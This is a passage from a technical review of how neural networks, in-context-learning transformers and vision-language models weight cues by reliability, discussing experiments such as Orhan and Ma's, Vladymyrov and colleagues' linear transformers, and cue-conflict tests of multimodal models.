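When Orhan and Ma fixed the input-to-hidden connections at random values and trained only the output connections, the fractional error in cue combination exceeded 100%, meaning that the error was more than twice the ideal. A theoretical result helps to explain this. With n hidden units and d input dimensions, the approximation error scales as 1/n if the hidden units are trainable, but as 1/n^(2/d) if they are fixed. With 100 inputs, halving the error therefore takes twice as many trainable units, but 2^50 times as many fixed ones. These are general scaling results rather than predictions for this task, but they agree in direction with the simulations.

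A more brain-like architecture made much less difference. Orhan and Ma trained recurrent networks with four excitatory units for every inhibitory one. Excitatory units could only increase the activity of other units, and inhibitory units only reduce it. The input arrived over 10 time steps and carried the same total information as the feedforward networks' input. The answer came from the last step. These networks did slightly worse than the feedforward ones.

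The task also doesn't need a large hidden layer. The number of hidden units needed for a fractional error of 10% grew roughly as the number of inputs to the power 0.245, so ten times as many inputs required only about 1.8 times as many hidden units. Orhan and Ma attribute this to the smoothness of the ideal function, which depends on the input through just a few weighted sums. Small networks therefore perform well partly because the task is easy.

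### Later networks for motion, sight and sound

In *How multisensory neurons solve causal inference*, Rideaux, Storrs and colleagues (2021) used images instead of simulated spikes. Their network, MultiNet, received short sequences of moving natural scenes and a simulated signal from the vestibular system, the balance organs of the inner ear. It estimated the observer's own motion and the motion of the scene, and judged whether the two inputs had a common cause. It was trained on 48,000 input pairs and tested on another 16,000.

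To measure cue weighting, Rideaux and colleagues replaced the scenes with moving dots and shifted the visual and vestibular headings by 9° in opposite directions. Averaged over five networks, the estimates of self-motion lay closer to the visual heading when all the dots moved coherently and closer to the vestibular heading when only 60% did, a pattern monkeys had also shown.

The training target makes this result hard to interpret. For self-motion, MultiNet was trained to output the unweighted average of the visual and vestibular velocities, which could differ. The ideal answer to that problem is the average of the two separate estimates, as in the eye-and-head task, so training did not require the network to learn the two-cue weighting rule. Shrinkage toward the prior mean could still produce the observed shift. Suppose each velocity has a Gaussian prior with mean 0 and variance 4, and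 the readings are +2 from vision and −2 from the vestibular input. With almost no noise in either reading, the average is 0. If only the visual noise increases, to a variance of 4, the visual estimate shrinks to +1 and the average becomes −0.5, closer to the vestibular reading. This shift requires no comparison of the two reliabilities, because each estimate depends only on its own noise.

Rideaux and colleagues found a bias towards small velocities in the network's connections, which they think reduces error under uncertainty. The test stimuli may also have contributed to the shift in MultiNet's answers, because the training scenes always moved as a whole. A partly random dot pattern was therefore new to the network and might have produced a weaker visual response. Rideaux and colleagues also report precision consistent with optimal integration, but a plain average achieves that when the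 two cues are about equally reliable. MultiNet's answers did shift, but this is weaker evidence for the weighting rule than the same shift in Orhan and Ma's networks, whose two inputs were measurements of one quantity.

Even clear reliability weighting would not show that a network had inferred whether its cues shared a source. As the review *Decoding self-motion* points out, models that assume a common source from the start predict the same weighting.

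Networks that combine sight and sound have mostly learned a different task, deciding whether flashes, clicks or both come faster or slower than 12.5 per second. In *Reward-based training of recurrent neural networks for cognitive and value-based tasks*, a 150-unit network learned this from rewards. Its precision with both senses was close to the sum of its precisions with each alone, as the ideal rule predicts. *Diverse and flexible behavioral strategies arise in recurrent neural networks* (Wierda, Dora and colleagues, 2025) trained 200 networks of the same size on a simplified version and tested each on 8,192 trials. On average, the networks were faster and more accurate with both senses than with one.

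In both experiments the flashes and clicks always indicated the same rate, so the cue weights cannot be inferred from the answers. Fixed weights could also explain the near-ideal precision if the noise level of each sense stayed constant.

Wierda and colleagues' more useful finding is that networks with the same architecture and training procedure, differing only in their random starting connections, varied widely in accuracy, speed and bias towards one answer. The best accuracy among the networks was higher with two senses than with one, but the worst was about the same. An average over networks can therefore show a benefit that some of them hardly have. Ghosh and Butler recommend reporting how often and under what conditions a trained network reproduces a behaviour, not only that it can.

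A network can also learn the right cue weights by imitation. *Setting up for failure* (2025) describes networks trained on the simulated answers of a Bayesian observer that locates a sound while seeing a possibly unrelated visual cue. Reliability weighting in such a network would show that it had copied the observer well, but not that a network trained on true locations would learn the same rule.

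### Networks that rely too much on one input

The larger fusion networks that engineers build to combine inputs such as colour images, depth maps and medical scans often fail to use all their inputs well. *Reducing Unimodal Bias in Multi-Modal Semantic Segmentation with Multi-Scale Functional Entropy Regularization* (2025) describes networks that label each part of a scene but favour the input that is easiest to learn from or most informative. Their performance can then fall sharply when that input is missing or unreliable, for example when the colour image is corrupted.

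One cause seems to arise during training. *Understanding and Overcoming Cross-modal Fusion Bias in Multimodal Anomaly Detection* (2026) examines three systems that detect anomalies from colour and depth. In all three, one input suppressed learning from the other, even though a network trained on the suppressed input alone performed well. Slowing learning from the dominant input early in training improved combined performance. A plausible explanation is that once a network has learned from the easier input, little error remains to drive learning from the harder one.

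*When Fusion Fails* (2026) tests reliance by removing one input at a time from networks that outline structures in medical images. In one network, Swin-UNETR, removing the T1 scan (a type of MRI) cut the Dice score, a measure of overlap with the correct outline, by 69.6%. The training gradients had made the inputs' contributions look more balanced, so gradients are a poor guide to how much a network relies on each input. The drop alone does not prove that the network relied too heavily on T1, though, because an ideal estimator would also do worse without its most informative scan.

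Explicitly estimating uncertainty does not necessarily solve the problem. Some systems estimate the noise in each input on every example and give noisier inputs less weight. *Unbiased Dynamic Multimodal Fusion* (2026) finds that these estimates become unreliable under extreme noise. An input that already contributes little can also lose influence twice, once through the network's existing bias and again through its high estimated uncertainty. As a result, these systems can perform worse than ones with fixed weights. The proposed remedy can still confuse unfamiliar examples with noisy ones, because rare classes also produce high uncertainty.

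The failures show that a network trained on useful inputs may not use them well, though none of this measures cue weights against an ideal estimator.

Orhan and Ma's training conditions were unusually favourable for learning to weight cues by reliability. Their two inputs had the same format, and every pair of gains was equally common. Suppose instead that a colour cue has a variance of 1 on 99% of trials and 16 on the remaining 1%, while a depth cue always has a variance of 4. A network that gives colour a fixed weight of 0.8 has an average squared error of about 0.90, compared with 0.82 for one that uses the ideal weights on each trial. Learning to adjust the weights therefore reduces the average training error only slightly, even though on the rare noisy trials it reduces the error from 10.4 to 3.2.

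### What the answers can rule out

Behaviour can exclude particular rules. For example, fixed weights cannot produce the rising curve that Orhan and Ma measured. Ghosh and Butler describe an even more decisive family of tasks. At the extreme, an observer who only adds up the evidence from each sense can do no better than chance, so above-chance performance shows that the observer is combining the senses in some other way.

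But a behavioural test only measures how answers depend on inputs, and different mechanisms can produce the same dependence. In one set of simulations that Ghosh and Butler review, recurrent models used quite different mechanisms to reproduce the benefit of having two senses. In one mechanism, the strongest signal alone determined the answer, while another added the signals and a third depended on previous trials.

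The cue-weight curve cannot distinguish a network that calculates each cue's variance from one that merely pools spikes if both give the same answer to every input. More cue-conflict trials would not help, so an experimenter has to examine or change the networks' internal activity. Orhan and Ma began to do this by testing whether the hidden layer preserved the width of the posterior.

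## Transformers that learn a regression from examples in the prompt

Orhan and Ma's networks received each cue's reliability as part of the cue's input activity. A transformer doing in-context regression usually has to infer the noise level from how well the examples in a single prompt fit one function.

### From least squares to choosing by noise level

Garg and colleagues trained their transformer on noise-free linear functions of 20 inputs, then added noise to the outputs in the test prompts. The transformer's error stayed close to that of least squares, except when the prompt had about 20 examples. The ideal estimator for the noisy prompts would have shrunk its answers, but the noise-free training did not reward shrinkage, and Garg and colleagues did not expect the transformer to have learned it.

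With 20 noisy examples and 20 coefficients, least squares fits the noise exactly, and its error rises sharply. Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Robustness of In-Context Learning with Noisy Labels*, found that a similar transformer, also trained without noise, kept improving at this point. This is probably because the network only approximates the least squares solution, which damps the estimate in directions where the examples carry little information. The damping resembles shrinkage but requires no estimate of the noise.

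Cheng and colleagues also trained separate transformers on outputs with different amounts of noise. When the standard deviation of the test noise exceeded 0.5, the transformers trained with more noise did better than those trained with little or none. A fixed amount of shrinkage could explain the improvement, because each transformer was trained at a single noise level.

A network can hold such a fixed amount in its parameters. *In-context denoising with one-layer transformers* (2025) derives the best attention parameters for a related task, cleaning up a noisy vector. These parameters include the noise variance as part of a fixed number, 1/(signal variance + noise variance). Noise in training does not always change the method a network learns. In *Symmetry Reveals Layerwise Dynamics* (2026), a transformer learned the same classification algorithm whether the labels were clean or 30% of them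 were flipped.

In 2022, Ekin Akyürek and colleagues first linked the choice of algorithm to network size by comparing transformers with several standard regression methods. According to Akram and Vikalo's summary in *Transformers as Implicit State Estimators* (2024), small transformers with short prompts behaved like gradient descent, which improves a fit in small steps. Medium-sized ones behaved like ridge regression, and large ones with long prompts behaved like least squares.

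*Transformers as Statisticians* (2023), by Yu Bai, Fan Chen and colleagues, proves that pretraining can produce a transformer that uses the examples in a prompt to select an algorithm when the noise level differs between prompts. Such a network can contain several versions of ridge regression, each suited to one noise level, and use the one that suits the examples. According to Vladymyrov and colleagues, the paper's experiments covered only two noise levels.

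### How close transformers come to the Bayesian predictor

The best answer for a transformer trained to minimize squared error is the posterior mean, for the same reason as in the small cue-combination networks. In *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, Wakayama and Suzuki (2026) split the transformer's error into the posterior variance, which no network can reduce, and a "Bayes gap", the squared difference between the network's answer and the posterior mean. They proved an upper limit on the gap for a simplified transformer that attends equally to every example. The limit falls as the number of training prompts grows, except for a term that reflects the network's limited size. If the test inputs come from a different distribution than the training inputs, the gap can grow in proportion to the distance between the two distributions. The analysis assumes that the noise variance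 is always the same.

Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, measured how far a transformer's predictions were from the exact Bayesian ones. The transformer saw six examples of a linear function of three inputs, with a noise variance of 0.25, and produced a probability distribution over the next output. The KL divergence between this distribution and the exact Bayesian one, which is zero when the two are identical, averaged 0.034 nats, against 0.22 for a network of similar size without attention. If the transformer's entire discrepancy were an error in the centre of the distribution, that error would be about a quarter of the predictive standard deviation.

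The match is fairly good, but much looser than on the discrete tasks, where the divergence was below 0.001 nats. The regression transformer was smaller and trained for fewer steps, which may explain part of the difference. The noise level never varied, so the result does not show that the transformer tracks it.

When the noise level varies, the network has to infer which level best explains the examples. *Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection* (Dalal, Misra and Parekh, 2026) studied this kind of inference in problems without noise. In one problem, each prompt showed input-output pairs from a function on the integers 0 to 15. The function was either a rotation, which adds a constant and wraps around after 15, or an arbitrary one-to-one mapping. If the two types are equally likely beforehand, three pairs that fit one rotation make it 99.5% probable that the function is a rotation.

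A transformer that saw the actual numbers came within 0.12 bits of the ideal uncertainty. When Dalal and colleagues replaced the numbers with symbols whose meanings changed in every prompt, the error rose to 1.28 bits, and a network 112 times larger also failed. Even with changing symbols, the transformer was almost perfect at recognizing functions that undo themselves, which requires matching symbols but no arithmetic. A transformer's ability to choose between hypotheses therefore depends on whether it can learn to compute the evidence that separates them, which for noise levels is mainly the size of the residuals.

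Residuals can also be misleading when a network can fit only some functions. *What can linear attention learn from nonlinear teachers in-context?* (Letey, Lu and colleagues, 2026) analysed a simplified attention mechanism on curved functions. The mechanism learned only the linear part of each function, and the rest added to its error as noise would. An ideal estimator that allowed for curves would treat a smooth departure from a straight line very differently from random scatter.

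An experimenter can state the noise level in the prompt so that the transformer doesn't have to infer it. Akram and Vikalo did this in a sequential task with a hidden state that changed over time. The prompt gave the noise variance as a number, along with the rules for how the state changed. The transformer's predictions closely matched those of the Kalman filter. However, the noise variance was constant within each sequence, and a close match averaged over many systems does not isolate the effect of the stated number. A more direct test would raise only that number, leave the observations unchanged, and check whether the effective learning rate fell.

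A transformer can also output its uncertainty directly. *Towards Better Understanding of In-Context Learning Ability from In-Context Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) describes a transformer that outputs both a prediction and a noise estimate for sequences whose noise level varies. A good noise estimate would show that the network can infer the noise, but the network could compute that estimate without using it to shrink the prediction.

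### A noise level that the prompt never states

Vladymyrov and colleagues studied a network simple enough to work through on paper. Each prompt had 20 examples of a linear function of 10 inputs. The noise level varied only between prompts and was not included in the prompt. In some experiments, the noise's standard deviation was drawn uniformly between 0 and a maximum of up to 7. In others, it was drawn from two values (1 and 3) or three (1, 3 and 5).

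The network was a linear transformer. Standard attention scores how well each pair of positions matches, then uses a softmax function to turn the scores into positive shares that add up to 1. Linear attention uses the raw scores. The network also had no nonlinear layers between its attention layers. This design is a drastic simplification, but standard attention can learn something similar. *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified* (2025) finds that trained softmax attention approximates a gradient-descent predictor on linear regression.

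Each example enters the network as an input x and an output y. The new input, whose output the network has to predict, enters with an output of 0. Every layer updates all these values, and the prediction is minus the new input's final output value. In the diagonal version of the network, each layer has just four adjustable numbers:

new x_i = x_i + ω_xx Σ (x_j · x_i) x_j + ω_xy y_i α

new y_i = y_i + ω_yx (α · x_i) + ω_yy λ y_i

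Here α is the sum of each input times its output, and λ is the sum of the squared outputs. The layer calculates both from the current values of the examples, which earlier layers may have changed.

The term with ω_yx does the basic fitting. Suppose again that two examples have an input of 1 and outputs of 2 and 6, so α is 8. If ω_yx is −0.5, the layer subtracts 4 from both outputs, leaving the residuals −2 and 2. It also changes the output value for a new input of 1 from 0 to −4. The prediction is the negative of this value, 4, which is the least squares answer. With more inputs, a single step rarely fits the function this well. The term with ω_xx spreads the inputs more evenly across directions, so later steps work better.

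### Two terms that respond to noise

The term with ω_yy multiplies every output by the same factor,

1 + ω_yy λ

If ω_yy is negative, a larger λ shrinks the prediction more. Suppose the second layer in the example has an ω_yy of −0.05 and its other three numbers are zero. After the first layer, λ is (−2)² + 2² = 8, so the factor is 0.6 and the prediction shrinks from 4 to 2.4. If both original outputs had been 4, the residuals and λ would have been zero, and the prediction would have stayed at 4.

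This layer's position matters because λ measures noise much better after earlier layers have subtracted most of the fit. Before any fitting, λ would have been 40 for the outputs 2 and 6, and 32 for two outputs of 4. Most of each value comes from the function itself, so a steep function with little noise can have the same λ as a shallow one with a lot of noise.

The term with ω_xy works through the step size. On its own, it changes the inputs and leaves the outputs alone. If the next layer then takes a gradient step, Vladymyrov and colleagues show that the effective step size is approximately

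−ω_yx (1 + ω_xy Σ r_i²)

where r_i is the residual of example i from the least squares fit. With a negative ω_xy, noisier examples lead to a smaller step. Starting from zero, a smaller step leaves the estimate closer to its prior value, so this too is a form of shrinkage.

The approximation ignores part of the change in the inputs. Including that part for these two layers gives an exact factor of 1 + ω_xy λ, where λ covers the fitted values as well as the residuals. With an ω_xy of −0.01, the outputs 2 and 6 give a factor of 1 − 0.4 = 0.6, and two outputs of 4 give 1 − 0.32 = 0.68. The step gets smaller with noise, but at this stage it depends mostly on how steep the function is. In later layers, residuals make up more of λ. The two terms are less distinct than they look, because both can depend on the same sum of squares.

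Vladymyrov and colleagues proved that a two-layer linear transformer with suitable parameters gives the ideal ridge regression answer at both of two known noise levels. The theorem assumes that the inputs have a variance of 1/n and that the number of examples n goes to infinity. The first layer uses only ω_yx, and the second only ω_yy.

The proof comes down to two equations with two unknowns. In this setting, the ideal coefficients are α/(1 + v), where v is the noise variance. λ approaches nv because the noise contributes far more to it than the function does. The network multiplies α by a × (1 + ω_yy nv), where a is the size of the first layer's step. For noise standard deviations of 1 and 3, the variances are 1 and 9, so the ideal multipliers are 1/2 and 1/10. Setting a to 0.55 and ω_yy n to −1/11 gives both multipliers exactly.

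The solution is poor between and beyond those two levels because the network's multiplier is a straight line in v and the ideal one is a curve. With a standard deviation of 2, the network would use a multiplier of 0.35 instead of 0.2. With a standard deviation of 4, it would use −0.25 instead of 0.06, which reverses the sign of the prediction. A good fit over a wide range of noise needs more layers. Vladymyrov and colleagues found that trained two-layer networks behaved much as if the noise had a single intermediate level. With three or more layers, performance improved quickly across the whole range.

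### The comparison with ridge regression

Vladymyrov and colleagues compared the trained networks with three kinds of ridge regression. The first used the same noise level for every prompt, tuned for each experiment. The second estimated the noise variance in each prompt from the least squares residuals. The third adjusted that estimate with a tuned multiplier and a tuned upper limit. The table shows how much each method's average squared error exceeds that of ridge regression with the true noise level. The networks have seven layers, and each figure is the best of five training runs.

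| Method | SD from 0 to 3 | SD from 0 to 5 | SD from 0 to 7 | SD of 1 or 3 | SD of 1, 3 or 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge, constant noise | 0.161 | 0.365 | 0.530 | 0.222 | 0.422 |
| Ridge, estimated noise | 0.034 | 0.068 | 0.092 | 0.051 | 0.084 |
| Ridge, tuned estimate | 0.023 | 0.049 | 0.068 | 0.021 | 0.054 |
| Linear transformer, full | 0.025 | 0.047 | 0.057 | 0.010 | 0.035 |
| Linear transformer, diagonal | 0.027 | 0.047 | 0.059 | 0.018 | 0.046 |
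| Linear transformer, restricted | 0.161 | 0.344 | 0.530 | 0.222 | 0.422 |

When the standard deviation was 1 or 3, the full network removed about 95% of the extra error of constant-noise ridge regression. No fixed amount of shrinkage could do this, so the network must have adjusted its shrinkage to the prompt. This is good behavioural evidence of reliability weighting, in the sense that the network weights the data against the prior.

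Beating ridge regression that uses an estimated noise level is less impressive. With 20 examples and 10 coefficients, only 10 degrees of freedom remain for estimating the noise, so the estimated variance is typically off by about 45%. The estimate also does not account for which noise levels are possible, which the networks could learn in training. The tuned version includes some of that knowledge, and it comes close to the networks or matches them when the range of noise is narrow.

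The comparison does not include an exact Bayesian benchmark for unknown noise, so the full network's remaining error of 0.010 could be unavoidable without knowing the noise, or it could come from a flaw in the network.

The full network had lower error than the diagonal network on the training noise levels of 1 and 3, but higher error on levels not used in training. The full network's extra parameters seem to have helped it fit those two levels more than they helped it learn a general rule for noise.

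### Training without the noise-dependent terms

The restricted network in the table, called GD++, has only the terms with ω_xx and ω_yx. With seven layers, its error equals that of constant-noise ridge regression to three decimal places in eight of the nine experiments with noise. Vladymyrov and colleagues conclude that GD++ may in effect be using a single noise level for all prompts.

The restricted network must behave this way because, without ω_yy and ω_xy, every step is proportional to the outputs. Doubling all the outputs in a prompt therefore exactly doubles the prediction, and the spread of the outputs cannot affect the amount of shrinkage. The best method with this property is ridge regression with the noise variance set to its average over prompts, so the restricted network can't beat well-tuned constant-noise ridge regression. The one apparent exception, 0.344 against 0.365, is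 probably due to imperfect tuning or a difference between test samples.

The comparison shows that a linear transformer needs at least one of the two missing terms to adapt to noise. It is weaker evidence about how a trained network adapts, because GD++ was trained separately and its remaining parameters settled at values that suit a network without those terms. The difference in error measures what training can achieve with and without the terms, rather than what they contribute in a particular network that has them.

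Removing a term before training can hide its contribution if another term can replace it. For example, if a researcher removed only ω_yy and the error stayed the same, the new network might have learned to do the whole job with ω_xy, even though a network with both terms relied heavily on ω_yy.

In shallow networks, the missing terms also improve the fit to noise-free data. With two layers and no noise, the diagonal network's error was 0.265 and that of GD++ was 0.341. From four layers on, the noise-free difference was negligible, so nearly all of the benefit in noisy experiments with deep networks comes from handling noise. An experimenter who looked only at shallow networks could easily attribute too much of the benefit to noise handling.

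Intervening on a trained network avoids these problems. The experimenter leaves the parameters and examples unchanged, clamps λ in one layer at the value it had in a noisier prompt, and checks whether the prediction shrinks. For a diagonal network, the equations guarantee some effect if ω_yy or ω_xy is nonzero. The values learned in training determine how large the effect is and whether it accounts for the network's sensitivity to noise.

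### Examples of unequal reliability

So far, all the examples in a prompt have had the same noise level. A linear transformer of this kind could not handle much more than this case, even if training rewarded it, because its prediction depends on the examples only through three kinds of sums: products of inputs, inputs times outputs, and squared outputs. If the noise is Gaussian and its level is the same for all the examples, these sums contain everything an ideal estimator needs.

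Sums over the examples don't give a linear transformer enough information when some examples are noisier than others. For example, two prompts might each contain three examples with an input of 1, with outputs of 0, 0 and 3 in the first prompt and −1, 2 and 2 in the second. In both prompts, the outputs add up to 3 and their squares add up to 9, so the linear transformer has to make the same prediction. An estimator that allowed for one bad output in each prompt would predict close to 0 for the first and close to 2 for the second.

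*Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens* (2024) proves that an attacker can make a one-layer linear transformer produce any prediction by adding one example to the prompt. Standard transformers have nonlinear layers, so they could in principle learn to discount such examples.

A search of arXiv found no experiment that tests whether each example's influence on the transformer's prediction is proportional to its inverse noise variance. Several experiments come close, but most measure error.

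Cheng and colleagues corrupted between 1 and 16 of the outputs in a prompt with errors of widely varying size. Their transformer had a lower error than least squares and the other simple methods. But least squares is easy to beat when some outputs are badly wrong, and they did not compare the transformer with an estimator that weights examples by reliability. The errors added to the outputs came from a Poisson distribution, whose values are never negative, so the corrupted outputs were biased as well as noisy. A network could also lower its error by shrinking every prediction, even if it treated corrupted and clean examples the same.

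In the main experiments of the same paper, the transformer did worse than the simple methods with "salt and pepper" noise, which adds a fixed positive or negative error to randomly chosen outputs. It also did badly with multiplicative noise, where examples with larger true outputs are noisier. Cheng and colleagues estimated that the transformer tolerated multiplicative noise up to a σ of 0.23 and ordinary Gaussian noise up to 0.45, but these thresholds are on different scales. The true outputs have a typical size of about 4.5, so a multiplicative σ of 0.23 produces errors of about 1.0, which is more noise than the transformer tolerated in the Gaussian case. The lower threshold is therefore not evidence that it failed to weight examples by reliability.

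*Understanding the Generalization of In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2025) reports a less favourable result, in which noise in 10 of 39 examples clearly increased the error on the 40th, wherever the noisy examples appeared in the prompt. The transformers evidently did not ignore the noisy examples, but the increase in error does not show how much those examples influenced the prediction relative to the clean ones.

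Other experiments mark the bad examples so that the network can recognize them. One task in *Can Mamba Learn How to Learn?* (2024) replaces 90% of the examples with the same dummy vectors. *How Can Mamba Learn In Context with Outliers and Generalize Provably?* (2025) adds a distinctive pattern to the inputs of examples with unreliable labels. It studies Mamba, an alternative to the transformer in which a gate controls how much each new item changes a running memory.

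The trained gates were almost closed for examples with the pattern and more open for clean ones. Mamba's classification error stayed below 1% even when nearly 80% of the examples were bad, whereas one-layer linear attention can tolerate at most half. The gate is a promising candidate for an uncertainty signal because it varies between examples and controls what enters the memory. But the task only requires the network to keep good examples and drop bad ones, while reliability weighting also requires intermediate weights.

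*Attention improves concentration when learning node embeddings* (2020) reports that learned attention weights closely matched inverse-variance weights. But the variances were those of the attention weights themselves, so the match is weak evidence that attention follows the noise in the data.

Designers can also build the weighting into the attention mechanism. *Robust Filter Attention* (2025) describes a mechanism that weights each source by its estimated precision. *Tabular Foundation Models for Weighted Regression and Classification* describes one that multiplies attention by a user-supplied weight for each example, mainly to correct for missing data. Success with either design would not show that an ordinary transformer learns the rule from training.

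Reading the attention weights of an ordinary transformer would also not show how much each example influences the prediction. *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (2026) points out that a source's influence also depends on the values it contributes and on later computations. A network could attend equally to all its examples and still weight them correctly by dividing each example's contribution by its noise variance before averaging.

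The missing test would therefore measure how much each example influences the prediction. A transformer would train on prompts that give each example's input, output and noise variance as separate numbers. The experimenter would then shift one output slightly and record how far the prediction moves. For example, a prompt could contain two examples with an input of 1 and variances of 1 and 4, followed by a new input of 1. With a standard normal prior on the slope, shifting the first output by 0.1 should move the prediction by 0.044, and shifting the second by the same amount should move it by 0.011. Swapping only the two stated variances should swap these effects. If the network used only the overall noise level, its prediction would move by about 0.028 in every case.

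A harder version would omit the variances and have the network infer them, for example from ten outputs of one instrument and ten of another. The measurement could follow *Testing and Improving the Robustness of Amortized Bayesian Inference for Cognitive Models* (2024), which trains networks to estimate quantities such as a mean from contaminated data, then traces how the estimate changes as one observation moves away from the rest. For one network, the curve resembled Tukey's biweight, a classical method in which an observation's influence first grows and then falls to zero as the observation becomes more extreme. For Gaussian noise with a stated variance, the ideal curve would be a straight line.

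## Language and vision-language models given conflicting cues

A vision-language model is a large language model that also accepts images. Companies train these models on huge collections of text and pictures in which no experimenter controls the noise, so researchers cannot calculate the ideal weight for each source from the training data, as Orhan and Ma could for their small networks. Researchers instead follow Ernst and Banks and derive the ideal weights from the model's errors when it is given each source alone.

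### One quantity as text and as an image

Ma, Wang and Fountas (2025) gave nine models three estimation tasks, each with a text version and an image version, in *Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs*. The models estimated the position of a marker on a line, the ratio of two line lengths, or the straight-line distance between the ends of a winding path. In the text versions, rows of typed characters represented the lines, and a written description represented the path. A model saw the text, the image or both, and answered with a number. Ma and colleagues divided the model's error by the error from always guessing the middle of the range.

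Their efficiency score divides a benchmark's error by the model's error when given both sources, so a score above 1 means the model beat the benchmark. The benchmark is a reliability-weighted average of the model's own text-only and image-only answers. One version sets the weights only from the variance of those answers, which favours a source that the model consistently misreads. The other first corrects the answers against the true values and allows for correlated errors. The final score averages the two.

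The consistency score is based on how much a model's answers shrink toward a prior value, rather than on cue weights. Ma and colleagues fit each model's answers as a weighted average of the true value and a fixed prior value. They make five changes that should increase the weight on the prior: constant blur, gradually increasing blur, a longer history of earlier trials, a stated range of earlier values, and an instruction to treat the data as noisy and act like a Bayesian observer. A model gains a point each time the weight rises or stays the same and loses one each time it falls. It gets no point if the weight exceeds 0.9, because a model with that weight almost ignores the stimulus. Over three tasks, the score ranges from −15 to 15. The score counts only the direction of each change, so a model can score well while adjusting far too little.

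GPT-5 Mini had the highest consistency score, about 11.9, but combined its sources inefficiently. On the path task, its error was 0.01 with text and 0.2 with the image. If these errors are pure noise, the optimal weight for the image is 0.01² / (0.01² + 0.2²), or about 0.25%. The image still affected GPT-5 Mini's answers when it had both sources. If the errors are independent, an image weight of just 5% raises the error by 38%. The low efficiency therefore shows that GPT-5 Mini gave the image too much weight, but that weight may still have been small.

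The result may also have a cause other than averaging. Ma and colleagues switched off extended reasoning in the other models but could only set GPT-5 Mini's to its lowest level, and they attribute its near-perfect text performance to the remaining reasoning. If adding an image made GPT-5 Mini calculate less carefully, its error would rise even if it did not use what the image showed.

When given both sources, Llama-4 Maverick had a lower error than the linear benchmark. This is possible because the benchmark uses only the model's answers to each source alone, whereas a model given both can use one to interpret the other. For example, it could take a rough position from the text and then examine the image around that position. A random forest, which can fit non-linear relationships, predicted Maverick's combined answers from its single-source answers better than a weighted average did. This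 suggests that Maverick combines the sources non-linearly, but it does not identify the rule.

The text and image in these tasks always showed the same value, so Ma and colleagues had to infer the weights from the model's errors on separate trials. On the line-ratio task, many models relied less on the image when it was noisy, as they should. But an error made with the image alone may not recur when the model also has the text, so weights inferred this way are less trustworthy than those from a controlled conflict.

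### A vague sentence and a blurred marker

Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, introduced deliberate conflicts between image and text and varied the reliability of both. The image showed a red marker on a ruled line from 0 to 1, and the marker became wider and the picture noisier over six levels. A sentence gave the marker's position either exactly or as an interval, such as "between 0.4 and 0.6", also over six levels. For each of the 36 combinations, they ran 250 trials in which the two sources agreed or differed by 0.05 or 0.10. They estimated the image's weight by regressing the answers on the image value and the midpoint of the interval.

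The ideal weight depends on how an observer should interpret the sentence. If the sentence is a noisy measurement with Gaussian error, the answer should move smoothly towards the midpoint of the stated interval. But an interval means only that the position lies somewhere inside it. If a sharp image shows the marker at 0.45 and the sentence gives the range as "between 0.4 and 0.6", the ideal answer is about 0.45, with no pull towards 0.5. Xie and Alanwar calculated the ideal under both interpretations, using each model's errors with the image alone and, for the Gaussian one, also its errors with the text alone.

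The table shows the slope of each model's image weight against the ideal weight. A slope of 1 means the model adjusted as much as the ideal observer, and a slope of 0 means it did not adjust at all. In the last column, the prompt no longer told the model to combine the sources.

| Model | Gaussian ideal | Interval ideal | Interval ideal, no instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 0.99 | 0.82 | not run |
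| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.64 | 0.43 | 0.58 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.52 |
| Idefics3-8B | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Phi-4-multimodal | 0.23 | 0.11 | 0.29 |

All six models adjusted in the right direction, and the five that ran without the instruction still did so. But two models that look almost ideal under the Gaussian assumption fall clearly short under the more appropriate assumption.

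The individual answers support reliability weighting less strongly than the slopes do. Depending on the model, 39% to 78% of the answers were exactly the midpoint of the interval. Switching between cues gives the same average weight as blending them, so much of the apparent weighting may come from models switching to the image more often when it is clearer.

The models also did badly at both extremes of image quality. When Xie and Alanwar removed the ruler, which made positions hard to read, five models gave the image an average weight of 0.00 to 0.07, against an ideal of 0.02 to 0.20. With a clean image and an exact sentence, Qwen3-VL-32B gave the image a weight of 0.70. Xie and Alanwar count this as over-use, but that is debatable, because a gap of 0.05 between a sharp marker and an exact number is much larger than the noise in either, so one source must be wrong. Testing the sentence alone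 measures how well a model can copy a number, not whether the number is true.

A second experiment put the image in conflict with the model's prior knowledge. Xie and Alanwar recoloured objects in photographs, for example making a banana purple, and asked for the colour of "the banana" or of "the object". On clean images, naming the object made the six models 4 to 9 percentage points less likely to report the colour shown. As the photographs lost colour, the relative effect of the name grew in five of the six models, as shrinkage predicts. They could not tell whether it grew by the right amount, because their Bayesian prediction failed a check on objects with no typical colour.

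### Adding up the evidence for two answers

In *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026) gave models 2,765 questions about documents, photographs and street scenes. For each question, the image supported one answer and a short passage supported another. The researchers blurred the image at six levels and replaced between 0% and 100% of the passage's words with random ones, also at six levels, giving 36 conditions. They measured how strongly a model preferred one answer to the other, because the answer to a question like "What colour is the traffic light?" usually cannot fall between two cues the way an estimate of length can.

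The preference is a log-odds score, the logarithm of the text answer's probability divided by the image answer's probability. It is positive when the model favours the text answer. Barua and colleagues measured it with the question alone, with the passage added, with the image added, and with both. Under Bayes' rule, the log-odds after seeing a source equal the log-odds before it plus the evidence from that source. Subtracting the question-only score, π, from the text-only score therefore gives the evidence from the text, e_T, and the same subtraction for the image gives e_V. If the two sources are independent once the answer is known, their evidence simply adds up. Barua and colleagues let each source have its own fixed multiplier:

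score with both = β_T e_T + β_V e_V + π

A calibrated observer would have β_T = β_V = 1. For Qwen3.5-4B on document images, the fitted multipliers were β_T = 0.54 and β_V = 0.82. With clean inputs, the average evidence was 4.4 for the text answer and 3.0 for the image answer, so their contributions to the score were about 2.4 and −2.5 and nearly cancelled. If blur reduced the image evidence from 3.0 to 1.0, its contribution would shrink to −0.8. Ignoring the small prior term, the score would rise to about 1.5, an 82% preference for the text answer, without any change in the multipliers.

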